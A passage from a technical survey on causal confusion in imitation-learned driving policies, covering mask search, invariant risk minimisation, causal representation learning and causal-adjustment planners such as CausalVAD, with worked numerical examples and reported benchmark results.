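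A simulator removes the danger and lets the developer choose what happens, which matters because most drives contain few hazards. If a pedestrian stepped out on one route in 100, there would be a 61% chance that a pedestrian would never step out in a search of 50 routes, in which case a mask that hid pedestrians could earn full reward. *BranchDrive* (2026) replays the same route in CARLA once for each of a fixed set of driving interventions, applies the intervention for 2.5 seconds, and then lets an expert recover. A mask search could replay routes in the same way to compare masks at the moment a hazard appears.

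The simulated scenes must also include some where the shortcut and the cause do not occur together. If cones block the lane on every test route, comparing rewards will not identify the right mask.

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) change only the starting conditions and let the expert drive, which avoids driving with wrong masks. At the first moment of a run, nothing earlier in the run can link the shortcut to the hazard. If the developer places the hazard at a random distance, that distance affects the expert's next few actions but not the brake light in the first frame.

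For each factor, the method looks for a variable of the starting state that is statistically related both to the factor and to one of the expert's first actions. If it finds none, it hides the factor. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough runs and under their assumptions, the method never hides a real cause. However, it may keep a shortcut that shares a starting variable with a cause. The method needs no rewards or extra questions, but it requires separate factors, measurements of the true starting state and an expert whose behaviour follows the same rules throughout the run.

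The method was tested on CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, and Reacher, a two-jointed arm. In both tasks, the previous action was drawn in a corner of the image. The masked policies did much better than plain cloning on both. On CartPole they came close to policies for which a person had covered that corner, while on Reacher a gap remained, probably because the β-VAE had not fully separated the factors. For driving, a simulator or a closed test track could provide the random starts.

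Comparing masks on recordings also avoids trial drives. *Masked Imitation Learning* (2022) trains a policy with and without each input in turn and keeps the version with the lower validation loss. The validation data must come from conditions in which the shortcut fails, because on ordinary held-out drives the method would keep the brake light as an input.

Edited recordings could supply such conditions. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased a pedestrian from real camera frames, or darkened the frames to look like night, and measured how the plans of six finished policies changed. When the plan made with the pedestrian erased came within a metre of the pedestrian's position, only 1.9% of the policies' responses to the visible pedestrian were genuine avoidance. They used the edits to audit policies, not to choose masks, but a developer could use such edits to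 reject any mask under which erasing a pedestrian in the car's path leaves the plan unchanged.

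## Learning causal factors from several environments

The mask search can hide a shortcut only if the encoder represents it as a separate factor, which a β-VAE does not guarantee. Causal representation learning aims to recover separate factors and the causal links between them. Recovering these could make shortcuts easier to hide and policies easier to adapt. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest that a change of setting usually alters only a few of the mechanisms behind the data. A developer who takes a policy from Paris to London might then retrain only the part that depends on which side of the road cars drive on.

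### Why recordings alone do not determine the factors

Suppose a scene has two independent factors, the distance to a pedestrian (c₁) and the brightness of the sky (c₂), and each follows a standard normal distribution after rescaling. Now define two mixtures:

u = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and v = (c₁ − c₂)/√2.

These are also independent and standard normal, and together they contain the same information as c₁ and c₂. An encoder that outputs u and v therefore explains the recorded images as well as one that outputs c₁ and c₂, but no mask over u and v can separate the pedestrian from the sky. More recordings do not help, because both encoders predict the same distribution of images.

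Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that this problem extends beyond normal distributions. Any set of independent factors has infinitely many mixed alternatives that fit unlabelled data equally well, so choosing between them requires extra assumptions or information. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2022) argue that observational data alone also cannot reveal factors that influence one another. They prove that pairs of observations from before and after a random intervention are enough under mild assumptions, even without a record of what the intervention changed. For driving, each pair would be two images of the same moment that differ only because of an intervention, such as switching a traffic light. Such pairs would have to come from a simulator, since they can't be collected on real roads.

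### Learning from actions over time

Video is a more practical source of information. In *CITRIS*, Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022) learn causal factors from image sequences and a record of which factors someone changed at each step. The record does not have to include the new values. They prove that the method can recover the part of each factor that the interventions affect. They also prove that if interventions only ever change two factors together, or never change either, no method can separate them in some cases.

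*BISCUIT* (2023), from the same group, drops the requirement to know which factors changed. It needs only a record R(t) of the action at each step, such as the movement of a robot arm. The true variables C₁, …, C_K are hidden, and the camera image X(t) is a function of them. Each variable has an unknown switch Iᵢ(t), which is 0 or 1 depending on the action and the previous state. The switch selects one of two ways in which the variable can develop:

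p(C(t) | C(t−1), R(t)) = ∏ᵢ p(Cᵢ(t) | C(t−1), Iᵢ(t)).

Let Δᵢ be the difference that the switch makes to the log-probability of Cᵢ(t):

Δᵢ = log p(Cᵢ(t) | C(t−1), Iᵢ = 1) − log p(Cᵢ(t) | C(t−1), Iᵢ = 0).

The theorem concerns a learned model of this form that gives the image sequences the same probabilities as the true process. The model's variables are then the true ones, apart from their order and an invertible rescaling of each, under two conditions:

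1. Every variable has a distinct interaction pattern. Whatever the previous state, no variable's switch is a function of another variable's switch as the action varies.
2. The switches have sufficiently varied effects. Either the second derivative of Δᵢ with respect to Cᵢ(t) is non-zero for at least one previous state, at every value of Cᵢ(t), or there are K + 1 previous states for which the K lists of first derivatives are linearly independent.

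The mixtures u and v show why the switches help. Suppose an action can raise the mean of c₁ from 0 to 1, the mean of c₂ from 0 to 1, or both. Each true factor then has two possible means, but the mean of u can be 0, 0.71 or 1.41. A single on-off switch cannot produce three values, so the data now rule the mixtures out. If the effects do not depend on the previous state, K variables can need as few as log₂ K, rounded down, plus 2 different actions, which is eight for 100 variables.

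### What driving logs lack

*BISCUIT* recovered the variables accurately in three datasets modelled on robotics. A driving log differs from these in several ways.

| Requirement | Does a driving log meet it? |
|---|---|
| The image determines every variable | No. A van can hide a pedestrian, and a single frame does not show speeds |
| There are no hidden common causes | Rarely. A siren can affect several drivers at once |
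| Variables influence one another only from one step to the next | Approximately, at a high frame rate |
| Each variable has two modes, which the action selects | Sometimes. The brake light is on or off, but a pedal changes speed by degrees |
| Every variable has a distinct interaction pattern | No. The driver's controls do not change traffic lights or the weather |
| The switches have sufficiently varied effects | Probably. The effect of braking depends on the car's speed and position |
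| The learned model fits the true process exactly | Only approximately, with limited data |

The requirement for distinct patterns is the most serious obstacle. A variable that never responds to the recorded action breaks this condition, because its switch is always 0 and a constant counts as a function of any other switch. The things that make an expert brake, such as a red light or a pedestrian stepping out, are mostly variables of this kind. R may include any recorded outside influence, so a log from a city's signal controller could help with the traffic lights, but there is no similar record of why a pedestrian steps out.

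Another difficulty is that the expert acts consistently. The condition concerns different actions from the same previous state, but a good driver brakes nearly every time a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead, so the log contains little evidence of what the other actions would have changed.

In a simulator, the developer can change the lights, pedestrians and cones separately and record each change, which is the information *CITRIS* requires. If cones and blocked lanes only ever changed together, the method could not separate them.

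### Predictions that hold in every city

With recordings from several environments, a developer can look for inputs whose link to the expert's action is the same in all of them. This is a more modest aim than recovering every factor. If cities differ in scenery and traffic but drivers respond to hazards in the same way, the link from hazards to braking will be stable, while accidental links may vary.

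In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a statistical test called invariant causal prediction. It checks for every set of inputs S for which P(action | inputs in S) is the same in all environments, and reports as causes only the inputs that belong to every set that passes. The method works for separate variables, but not directly for pixels.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns the features as well. An encoder φ turns the observation into features, and a final layer g turns the features into a prediction. Let Rᵉ(φ, g) be the average loss in environment e. In the notation of Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, the aim is to

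minimise over φ and g: (1/|E|) Σₑ Rᵉ(φ, g),

subject to g minimising Rᵉ(φ, ·) in every environment e.

Here |E| is the number of environments. The constraint means that nobody could improve the final layer by refitting it to one city. Checking this exactly would require solving a separate minimisation for each city inside the main one, so in practice developers use a penalty:

minimise (1/|E|) Σₑ [ Rᵉ(φ, g) + λ‖∇_g Rᵉ(φ, g)‖² ].

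The gradient ∇_g Rᵉ is zero when no small change to g would reduce the loss in that city.

An invented example shows which features this method accepts and rejects. Two cities each supply 1,000 frames, and the expert brakes in 100 of them. In city A, billboards stand before busy junctions, while in city B they line open roads. In both cities, mailboxes stand on residential streets, where pedestrians are common.

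| Frames | City A: braking | City B: braking |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with a billboard | 80 (40%) | 4 (2%) |
| 800 without a billboard | 20 (2.5%) | 96 (12%) |
| 200 with a mailbox | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| 800 without a mailbox | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) |

If the developer pools the cities, the expert brakes in 21% of frames with a billboard and 7.25% of those without, so ordinary training uses the billboard. With squared error as the loss, the gradient for the billboard prediction is 2 × 0.2 × (0.21 − 0.40) = −0.076 in city A and +0.076 in city B. Ordinary training settles on these pooled rates because the two gradients average to zero. IRM squares the gradients before averaging, so they no longer cancel. The gradient for frames without a billboard has the same size, which brings the total penalty to 0.0116.

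| Feature used | Average squared error | Penalty | Total with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Billboard | 0.0870 | 0.0116 | 0.0985 |
| Mailbox | 0.0800 | 0 | 0.0800 |

When λ is above about 0.26, using the billboard is worse than using nothing, so IRM drops it. Using the mailbox lowers the error and incurs no penalty, so IRM keeps it. Like the brake light, the mailbox remains useful to any network that misses some hazards. The invariance test in Guo and colleagues' audit failed to detect mailboxes for the same reason.

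Invariant causal prediction is more conservative because it reports only the inputs that belong to every set that passes its test. Both cities have the same overall rate of braking, so the empty set also passes, and the method reports no causes. This avoids identifying the mailbox as a cause but leaves the developer with no inputs to use in a policy. To reject the mailbox and keep the hazard, the developer needs a third city where mailboxes stand somewhere else.

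### Where invariant risk minimisation fails

Two cities may not be enough even when every shortcut varies between them. Suppose palm trees are as common as billboards and never appear in the same frame as one. The expert brakes in 2% of palm-tree frames in city A and 40% in city B, the reverse of the pattern for billboards. A network might learn a feature that means "billboard or palm tree". The expert brakes in 21% of those frames in both cities, so the combined feature passes.

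Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that, in a linear model, IRM can select spurious features unless there are more environments than spurious features. With nonlinear features, a solution can almost satisfy IRM's objective in training and still behave like an ordinarily trained network when the test conditions are different enough. They found similar weaknesses in several close variants of IRM. Also in 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz reported that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as specialised methods, including IRM, on a set of image-classification benchmarks.

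One remedy is to collect data from more environments, chosen so that the suspected cues vary independently. Another is to change the training objective. Kartik Ahuja and colleagues proved in 2021 that adding an information bottleneck to the objective repairs some of the failures in linear classification. Neither remedy removes a shortcut like the mailbox, which is equally reliable in every training city.

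IRM can also reject a real cause if the strength of its effect varies between environments. For example, drivers might brake for 80% of pedestrians waiting at the kerb in one city and 30% in another, although pedestrians influence drivers in both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and add a second encoder for style, because their penalty tends to discard local styles of movement along with the spurious features.

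### Evidence from forecasting pedestrians

Most traffic experiments with these methods test forecasting, in which a network predicts where other road users will go. Liu and colleagues used recordings of pedestrians at five locations. They paired each position with an artificial noise reading, σ = α(γ + 1), where γ measures how much the pedestrian's velocity changes over the next eight steps. A network can therefore use the reading to predict upcoming turns. The reading imitates a real correlation, since people in crowds swerve more and are also harder to track accurately.

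The networks were trained on four locations, with the strength α set to 1, 2, 4 and 8, and tested on the fifth, with α up to 64. Shirahmad Gale Bagi, Schulte and colleagues (2023) repeated this test with their own method, GCRL, in *Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting*. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and true positions over 4.8 seconds.

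| Method | α = 8 | α = 16 | α = 32 | α = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.80 | 2.15 | 2.64 | 2.68 |
| Liu and colleagues, λ = 1 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.52 | 1.96 |
| Liu and colleagues, λ = 3 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Liu and colleagues, λ = 5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| GCRL | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Both methods reduce reliance on the shortcut, but they are less accurate than ordinary training at α = 8, a strength used in training. The comparison doesn't include a network that never receives the noise reading. Such a network would also be unaffected by α, and its error would show whether learning to ignore the reading is any better than deleting it.

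The advantage is smaller without the artificial reading. When Liu and colleagues trained on four of the original locations and tested on the fifth, their penalty reduced the error from 0.536 to 0.457 metres. The spread across five training runs of their method was 0.054 metres.

Their results on style confirm the drawback. In simulated crowds, they trained on people who kept 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 metres apart and tested on people who kept 0.6 metres apart. The error was 0.192 metres with ordinary training, 0.191 with the penalty, 0.112 with the style encoder and 0.107 with both. The style encoder also has more information, because it receives longer sequences showing how people behave in the new setting. Separating style did reduce the data needed for adaptation, as the sparse-shift hypothesis predicts. Retraining only the small style module on 128 samples worked as well as retraining the whole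 network on 320.

GCRL makes the separation explicit. It assumes a hidden factor Z that is common to all places, such as physical laws, and a hidden factor S that varies, such as walking style. Both influence a pedestrian's past path X and future path Y, so they are confounders. The network learns to infer them from the past path and then averages over them:

P(Y | do(X), place e) = ∫∫ P(Y | X, S, Z) P(S | e) P(Z) dS dZ.

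The network also has to reconstruct the past path from S and Z. Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues credit this requirement for the network's resistance to the noise reading.

They trained the method with five random seeds to check whether it recovered the same factors each time. After they allowed for rescaling and mixing within each factor, the correlation between runs was 0.956 for S but only 0.049 for Z, so Z, the supposedly invariant factor, was different in almost every run. Z was still useful for prediction. In a new simulated setting, the error was 0.105 with Z alone, 0.219 with S alone and 0.087 with both. A network can therefore generalise better without having identified the causes.

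### Forecasting vehicles in new cities

Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli (2024) extended the approach to vehicles in *CaDeT*, which is unrelated to the CADET audit. Their network needs no environment labels. An attention layer divides the information about each vehicle's surroundings into a causal part and a spurious part, with weights

softmax(qkᵀ/√d) and softmax(−qkᵀ/√d),

where q and k are learned vectors of length d that represent the vehicle and its surroundings. Whatever has a high weight in one part has a low weight in the other. Training then alters the average and spread of the spurious features at random, within a range estimated from the current batch of scenes, and penalises the variance of the prediction error across these alterations. In use, the network predicts from the causal part alone.

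CaDeT was trained on recordings from Miami, Pittsburgh and Austin and tested on the other cities in the dataset. Its average error, counting only the best of six predicted paths, was 0.638 metres, compared with 0.897 for Forecast-MAE. When all the cities appeared in training, the error was 0.713 metres for CaDeT and 0.837 for Forecast-MAE. CaDeT oddly did better in unfamiliar cities than in familiar ones. The two test sets probably differ in difficulty, so only the comparison between methods within each test is informative, and CaDeT was compared with only one other method.

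In the deletion test with Roelofs and colleagues' labels, removing the irrelevant road users changed the network's error by an average of 0.026 metres, compared with 0.141 for MultiPath++ and 0.072 for MTR, when all three were trained to predict the Waymo car's own path. This is more direct evidence that the network relies less on irrelevant traffic.

However, training alters only the part that the network itself has separated out as spurious. If the network wrongly places the mailbox in the causal part, training never alters the mailbox and so cannot expose the error. Real differences between cities avoid this problem because they do not depend on how the network separates the two parts. *Curb Your Attention* has a similar weakness. It uses a second network to estimate which road users influence one another and adds heavy noise to the information from the rest, so its forecasts depend on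 the accuracy of those estimates.

*A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Zong, Wang et al., 2026) designates half of the encoded map features as invariant, replaces the other half with random noise, and trains the network to make the same prediction with or without the noise. A simple equation of vehicle motion gives a first estimate of each path, which the network then refines.

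| Trained on | Tested on | Best earlier method (m) | New method (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, Pittsburgh only | nuScenes, Boston and Singapore | 1.036 | 0.897 |
| Waymo, six cities | nuPlan, four other cities | 0.745 | 0.720 |

The improvement of 0.025 in the second test is small. The same full method had an error of 0.897 on the first pair of datasets but 0.853 in a separate experiment on them, and this unexplained difference of 0.044 is larger than the improvement. The separate experiment does suggest that both ingredients help, since the error rose to 1.031 without the feature split and 1.010 without the motion equation. But all its training scenes came from Pittsburgh, so the network could not have learned which map features vary between cities. The noise may have helped simply by making the network rely on fewer features.

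### Invariant imitation

Forecasting does not involve choosing actions. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, apply invariance to a policy that does. Their method, ICIL, uses only recordings and needs at least two environments. It splits each observation into a shared part s and a remainder η that is specific to the environment. Training combines five aims:

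- The policy predicts the expert's action from s alone.
- A classifier tries to identify the environment from s, and the encoder learns to make this impossible.
- Together with the action, s and η must predict the next observation.
- s and η should share as little information as possible.
- The policy's actions should lead to observations that resemble the expert's, according to the learned prediction of what comes next.

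The last aim addresses covariate shift without a simulator, though it depends on the quality of those predictions.

ICIL assumes that the expert acts only on s, that the observations include every cause of the action, and that the environments differ only in features that do not influence the expert. The distribution of s must also be the same in every environment. This requirement is stronger than IRM's, and driving data will often violate it. If pedestrians appear in 10% of frames in one city and 2% in another, a classifier that predicts the first city whenever a pedestrian appears will be right five times out of six. Training would then push the encoder to discard the pedestrian. IRM compares only how the expert responds, so a difference in how often pedestrians appear is not a problem in itself.

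Bica and colleagues tested the policies in four simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. In three of them, they added copies of some state variables, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by random numbers between −1 and 1 in the test. ICIL consistently earned more reward than the other methods. These results show that an invariant representation can help in closed-loop control, at least when the input already lists the causes as separate variables and the researchers have added the spurious ones themselves.

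The ICIL paper also reports a test on hospital records, where the task was to predict when doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. An added variable matched the doctor's action 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 80% in the test. ICIL was right in 85.5% of test cases, and the best of the four existing imitation methods in 79.4%. Adding the IRM penalty raised the accuracy of plain behavioural cloning, one of those four methods, from 78.3% to 79.1%, but lowered the accuracy of the other three. In the simulated tasks, the penalty generally brought no improvement and made training less stable.

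The same principle can be applied in reinforcement learning. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that penalise features whose relation to future reward varies between environments. Such a method could learn to ignore a billboard that drivers happened to brake for, because needless braking earns no reward in any city. However, these methods need a reward signal, which driving logs lack.

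### From forecasting to driving

Many planners use forecasts of other road users, so more reliable forecasts in a new city should give them better information. The forecasting experiments also show that training can reduce a network's reliance on a scene cue whose meaning changes between places. A planner that learns from the same kind of recordings could use the same penalties.

But a network that predicts a pedestrian's path receives the true next position however wrong its prediction was, as in an open-loop test, whereas a driving policy's errors change where the car goes. The vehicle experiments also score only the best of six predicted paths, while a car has to follow one. A policy can therefore have the same average error as a good forecaster and still drift out of its lane or brake too late.

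Forecasting and driving policies differ most in how they should use past motion. Another vehicle's speed is a real cause of where it will be in two seconds, so a forecaster should use it in every city. For a policy, the car's own previous action is often a shortcut, and comparing cities will not reveal it. If the expert's brake changes state in 1% of frames in a quiet city and 2% in a busy one, copying the last action is right in 99% and 98% of frames, so the pattern looks almost the same in both. The pattern breaks only when the policy drives, so a developer still needs a method such as DAgger to expose the shortcut.

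Recent work applies causal ideas directly to planners. *CausalDrive* (2026) splits what the planner learns to predict, much as common rules can be separated from local style. One part of the planner predicts a nominal path that represents the driver's intention. Another predicts how the expert's actual path departs from the nominal one, given the surrounding traffic, and *CausalDrive* treats these departures as driving style. The split is meant to let the planner learn from less data, and does not in itself prevent either part from using a shortcut. *CausalVAD* instead adjusts for scene context inside the planner, and reports closed-loop results on Bench2Drive.

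## Building causal assumptions into end-to-end planners

Designers can build assumptions about cause and effect into a planner's network or training targets instead of searching the data for causes. Some designers start from an adjustment formula, which uses a causal graph to calculate the effect of an intervention from recordings alone. The result is valid only if the graph is correct and the network performs the calculation. Others call a design "causal" even though it involves no such calculation, and the only evidence for these designs is how well they drive.

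### Backdoor adjustment

Suppose a developer wants to know how an expert responds when the car ahead brakes. Let S be the lead car's braking, Y the expert's braking and Z the type of place, either a junction or somewhere else. Drivers brake more at junctions, so Z influences both S and Y and is a confounder:

S ← Z → Y, and S → Y.

The route from S to Y through Z is a backdoor path because it starts with an arrow pointing into S. It makes the two cars' braking correlate even if neither car affects the other.

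The table gives invented numbers for 1,000 scenes.

| Place | Scenes | Lead car brakes | Expert brakes when the lead car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 200 | 100 (50%) | 90 (90%) |
| Elsewhere | 800 | 40 (5%) | 24 (60%) |

The expert brakes in 114 of the 140 scenes with a braking lead car, so the observed probability P(Y | S) is 0.81. But 71% of those 140 scenes are at junctions, compared with 20% of all scenes. Backdoor adjustment weights each place by how common it is overall:

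P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_z P(Y | S, z) P(z) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.66.

If someone made lead cars brake at random moments, the expert would brake in 66% of cases.

The formula requires Z to block every backdoor path and to include no effects of S. The recordings must also contain lead cars braking both at junctions and away from them. If lead cars braked only at junctions, the 0.6 could not be estimated from the data.

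### Whether a planner should use the average

A planner that can detect junctions should brake with probability 0.9 at junctions and 0.6 elsewhere, as the expert does, rather than use the average of 0.66. Using the average everywhere would make its response too weak at junctions and too strong on open roads. If the junction is itself a reason to slow down, it is both a causal feature of the expert's braking and a confounder of the lead car's effect, and removing its influence would make the driving worse.

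The average matters more to a planner that cannot recognise junctions. Even then, 0.81 is the better prediction as long as lead cars brake in the same places as before, and 0.66 is better only if their braking no longer depends on location. The 0.66 figure also depends on how common junctions are. In a city where 60% of scenes are junctions, the same expert gives an adjusted probability of 0.78.

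The danger is that a network learns the response for one place and uses it in another. *CausalVAD* describes a planner that slows at empty junctions because cars often brake there, or reacts too slowly when a car brakes somewhere else. In the example, only 40 of 1,000 scenes show a lead car braking away from a junction, so errors in those scenes add little to the training loss. Correcting them requires a good estimate of P(Y | S, z) for each place z. The adjustment formula also uses these estimates, but its next step, averaging them over places, is not needed to correct the errors.

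### How CausalVAD subtracts context

*CausalVAD*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, builds backdoor adjustment into VAD-tiny, the smaller version of VAD. VAD represents a scene with vectors called queries, which describe the objects, the parts of the map, the motion of other road users and the car itself. Nobody has labelled the context Z in the recordings, so the method constructs a substitute:

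1. A trained VAD processes all the training recordings once, and the developers store its queries.
2. A clustering algorithm groups them around 10 object prototypes, 3 map prototypes and 6 motion prototypes. These numbers match the 10 object classes and 3 map classes in nuScenes and the 6 possible motions that VAD usually predicts for each road user.
3. The developers freeze the prototypes, insert two kinds of module into a new VAD and train it from scratch with the original loss.

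The perception module corrects the scores that the network uses to classify objects and map elements. Pedestrians and pushchairs often appear together, for example, so a pushchair might lead the network to classify something nearby as a pedestrian. The module compares a query q with the prototypes Z and subtracts a correction from the original scores:

weights = softmax(qZᵀ/√D)

corrected scores = original scores − λ · (weights · B).

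Here D is the length of the query, B is a learned matrix that turns prototypes into class scores, and λ is a learned strength for each class.

The interaction module edits queries before the network uses them to forecast motion or plan. An attention layer estimates c, the part of a query s that the prototypes can reproduce, and the module removes some of it:

s_clean = s − g ⊙ c,

where g is a learned gate with values between 0 and 1. For the car that cut in from the next lane, mentioned earlier, the module should subtract the straight-lane pattern from the car's motion query so that its sideways movement stands out.

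### From the formula to the subtraction

The supplement to *CausalVAD* calls the method a tractable approximation of backdoor adjustment and not a proof that the network identifies causal effects. Its main assumption is that context adds a separate bias:

φ(S, z) ≈ φ_causal(S) + λ · φ_spur(z),

where φ stands for the network's internal features or its scores before it converts them to probabilities. Context must therefore shift the score by the same amount whatever the lead car does.

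The junction example shows how strict this assumption is. When the lead car brakes, the odds that the expert brakes are 9 to 1 at junctions and 1.5 to 1 elsewhere, so a junction multiplies the odds by 6. Suppose that when the lead car does not brake, the expert brakes in 10% of scenes away from junctions. Under the assumption, the expert must then brake in exactly 40% of scenes at junctions. If the true figure is 70%, no single correction for "junction" can be right both when the lead car brakes and when it does not.

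The supplement also assumes that averaging the scores gives nearly the same result as averaging the probabilities. This assumption changes the adjusted figure only slightly, from 66% to 68%.

The next step of the derivation has a gap. The adjusted prediction is the causal part plus the average context effect. The derivation then uses the same sum for an ordinary network and subtracts the average, which would mean that the ordinary network was already right. But an ordinary network that cannot tell the places apart learns the context effect for the scenes in which lead cars brake, 71% of which are at junctions.

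The module itself follows the theory more closely than the derivation does. It weights prototypes by their similarity to the current query, so it can estimate that query's context effect. Under the additive assumption, subtracting this estimate and adding back the overall average would give the adjusted prediction. Later layers could learn to add the overall average because it is a constant.

However, nothing in the training objective makes the modules do this. The strengths and gates are trained with the same losses as the rest of the network, and any context that helps predict the expert lowers those losses. If drivers happened to brake near mailboxes, training could leave information about the mailboxes in the queries.

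The causal graph also describes VAD's internal data flow rather than causes and effects on the road. One of its arrows runs from the map queries to the motion queries, yet one module adjusts the map queries using motion prototypes. Backdoor adjustment excludes variables that the cause affects, because adjusting for them removes part of the effect the formula is meant to measure. A narrowing road, for example, matters partly because it makes other cars move over. Adjusting for motion could be justified if the aim were to isolate the map's direct effect, but the backdoor formula measures a different quantity. The subtraction layers are therefore inspired by the formula rather than an application of it.

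### CausalVAD's test results

On the nuScenes recordings, CausalVAD had an average path error of 0.54 metres and a collision rate of 0.11%, compared with 0.74 metres and 0.44% for VAD-tiny. With the interaction module alone, the figures were 0.57 metres and 0.19%, and with the perception module alone, they were 0.63 metres and 0.26%. Adding both modules to SparseDrive, a stronger planner, brought smaller gains, reducing path error from 0.58 to 0.53 metres and the collision rate from 0.08% to 0.06%.

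The modules also improved object detection and reduced the error in forecasting other road users' motion from 0.87 to 0.72 metres. Some of the improvement in planning may therefore come from better perception or from the extra layers. A comparison with same-sized modules that use random prototypes would show how much the context prototypes contribute, but *CausalVAD* does not report one.

The results for turns, which are uncommon in nuScenes, fit the causal explanation better. VAD-tiny's error was 43% higher in turns than on straight sections (1.07 against 0.75 metres), while CausalVAD's was 25% higher (0.69 against 0.55).

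The clearest test of a particular shortcut used false speed readings.

| Speed reading | VAD-tiny error (m) | Multiple of normal | CausalVAD error (m) | Multiple of normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 0.74 | 1 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Zero | 6.94 | 9.4 | 4.80 | 8.9 |
| Half the true speed | 3.80 | 5.1 | 2.84 | 5.3 |
| One and a half times the true speed | 4.08 | 5.5 | 3.26 | 6.0 |
| 100 metres per second | 18.31 | 25 | 6.01 | 11 |

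CausalVAD had the lower error in every row, but for the first three false readings this is mostly because its error was already lower with the normal reading. Those three readings increased both planners' errors by about the same factor. CausalVAD is clearly less sensitive only when the reading is 100 metres per second (360 km/h). Being less sensitive to an impossible reading is useful if a sensor fails, but it is little evidence of whether the planner will stay stopped at a green light because its speed is zero.

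The closed-loop results are more favourable. With the speed set to zero on Bench2Drive, CausalVAD kept 23% of its normal success rate and VAD-tiny kept 16%. At half the true speed, CausalVAD kept 82% and VAD-tiny kept 64%.

It is unclear how speed reaches VAD-tiny, because the supplement describes the baseline as having no ego-status inputs. Speed may enter through VAD's image alignment, which Tang and colleagues describe as using ego status. If so, a false speed would also distort the planner's representation of the scene, and the test would measure the effect of that distortion along with any reliance on speed as a shortcut.

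Another experiment added noise to the map queries. At the highest noise level, VAD-tiny's error rose from 0.74 to 2.35 metres and CausalVAD's from 0.54 to 0.86. The supplement presents this as evidence that the method cuts spurious links. But the noise also corrupts real causes, such as the position of the road's edge, so CausalVAD may simply use the map less.

In normal conditions on Bench2Drive, CausalVAD scored 49.83 and completed 19.42% of routes successfully, compared with 42.73 and 14.18% for VAD-tiny. DriveMoE, a 2025 planner with specialised subnetworks for different situations, reached 74.22 and 48.64%, though CausalVAD was at a disadvantage in CARLA because it had trained only on nuScenes. AdaptiveAD, which keeps ego status out of its scene branch and uses no adjustment formula, had a success rate similar to CausalVAD's, at 19.2%, but started from a different version of VAD.

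### Front-door adjustment and DeLL

Backdoor adjustment requires data on the confounder. If nobody recorded it, front-door adjustment can sometimes estimate the effect using a mediator, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome.

Suppose a siren that the recordings do not contain makes both the lead driver and the expert brake. The lead car's braking (X) also closes the gap between the cars (M), and the expert brakes (Y) because the gap is closing. Front-door adjustment works if X affects Y only through M, no hidden variable influences both X and M, and X blocks every backdoor path from M to Y. The formula is

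P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′).

In another invented example, the lead car brakes in 20% of scenes. The gap closes in 80% of those scenes and in 10% of the others. The table shows how often the expert brakes.

| | Gap closes | Gap stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car brakes | 90% | 50% |
| Lead car does not brake | 70% | 10% |

The inner sum gives the effect of the gap on the expert. It averages each column using the overall 20% and 80% shares, so a closing gap is no longer evidence of a siren. The result is 74% for a closing gap and 18% for an open one. The outer sum applies the lead car's effect on the gap: 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.63. The observed figure is higher, at 82%, because the siren often makes both drivers brake.

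The calculation fails if the expert also reacts to the lead car's brake lights before the gap changes, because the lead car then affects the expert's behavior without going through the mediator.

*Deconfounded Lifelong Learning for Autonomous Driving via Dynamic Knowledge Spaces* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the front-door idea in DeLL, a planner that learns driving skills one after another. DeLL groups scene features and expert paths with a Dirichlet process mixture model, which can add clusters as new kinds of data arrive. The cluster centres serve as the mediator. An attention layer finds the centres most similar to the current scene and mixes them into the planner's features.

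DeLL is analogous to front-door adjustment but does not carry out the formula. It adds the original features back to the mixture, so information can reach the plan without passing through the cluster centres. It also does not average over the other possible inputs x′, which is how the formula removes the hidden confounder's influence.

The module still raises DeLL's score on Bench2Drive from 83.39 to 86.86 and its success rate from 64.55% to 68.63%. These gains could come from the module acting as a memory of typical scenes and manoeuvres, even if it removes no confounding.

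The tests of sequential learning support that explanation. Du and colleagues taught planners five skills in turn and measured success after each stage. DeLL averaged 50.73%, compared with 44.54% for TransFuser++, the planner it builds on. But TransFuser++ averaged 50.65% when combined with PackNet, an existing method that protects parts of a network from later training and has no causal component. PackNet took twice as long to train.

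One of Du and colleagues' examples does involve a likely shortcut. TransFuser++ learned to pull out of a parking space but later predicted the wrong speed in the same situation. They suggest that it had learned to associate a stationary vehicle ahead with zero speed. DeLL was trained in the same sequence and still predicted the speed correctly.

### A path without traffic, then a correction

*CausalDrive* (November 2026) divides the training target instead of adjusting the features. A car that is about to turn left and a car that is overtaking may both move into the left lane, so a short recorded path does not show which of the two the driver was doing. The method therefore first constructs the path the car would take if there were no other road users. It treats this nominal path as an approximation to an intervention that removes all the traffic:

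nominal path ≈ path | do(traffic = none).

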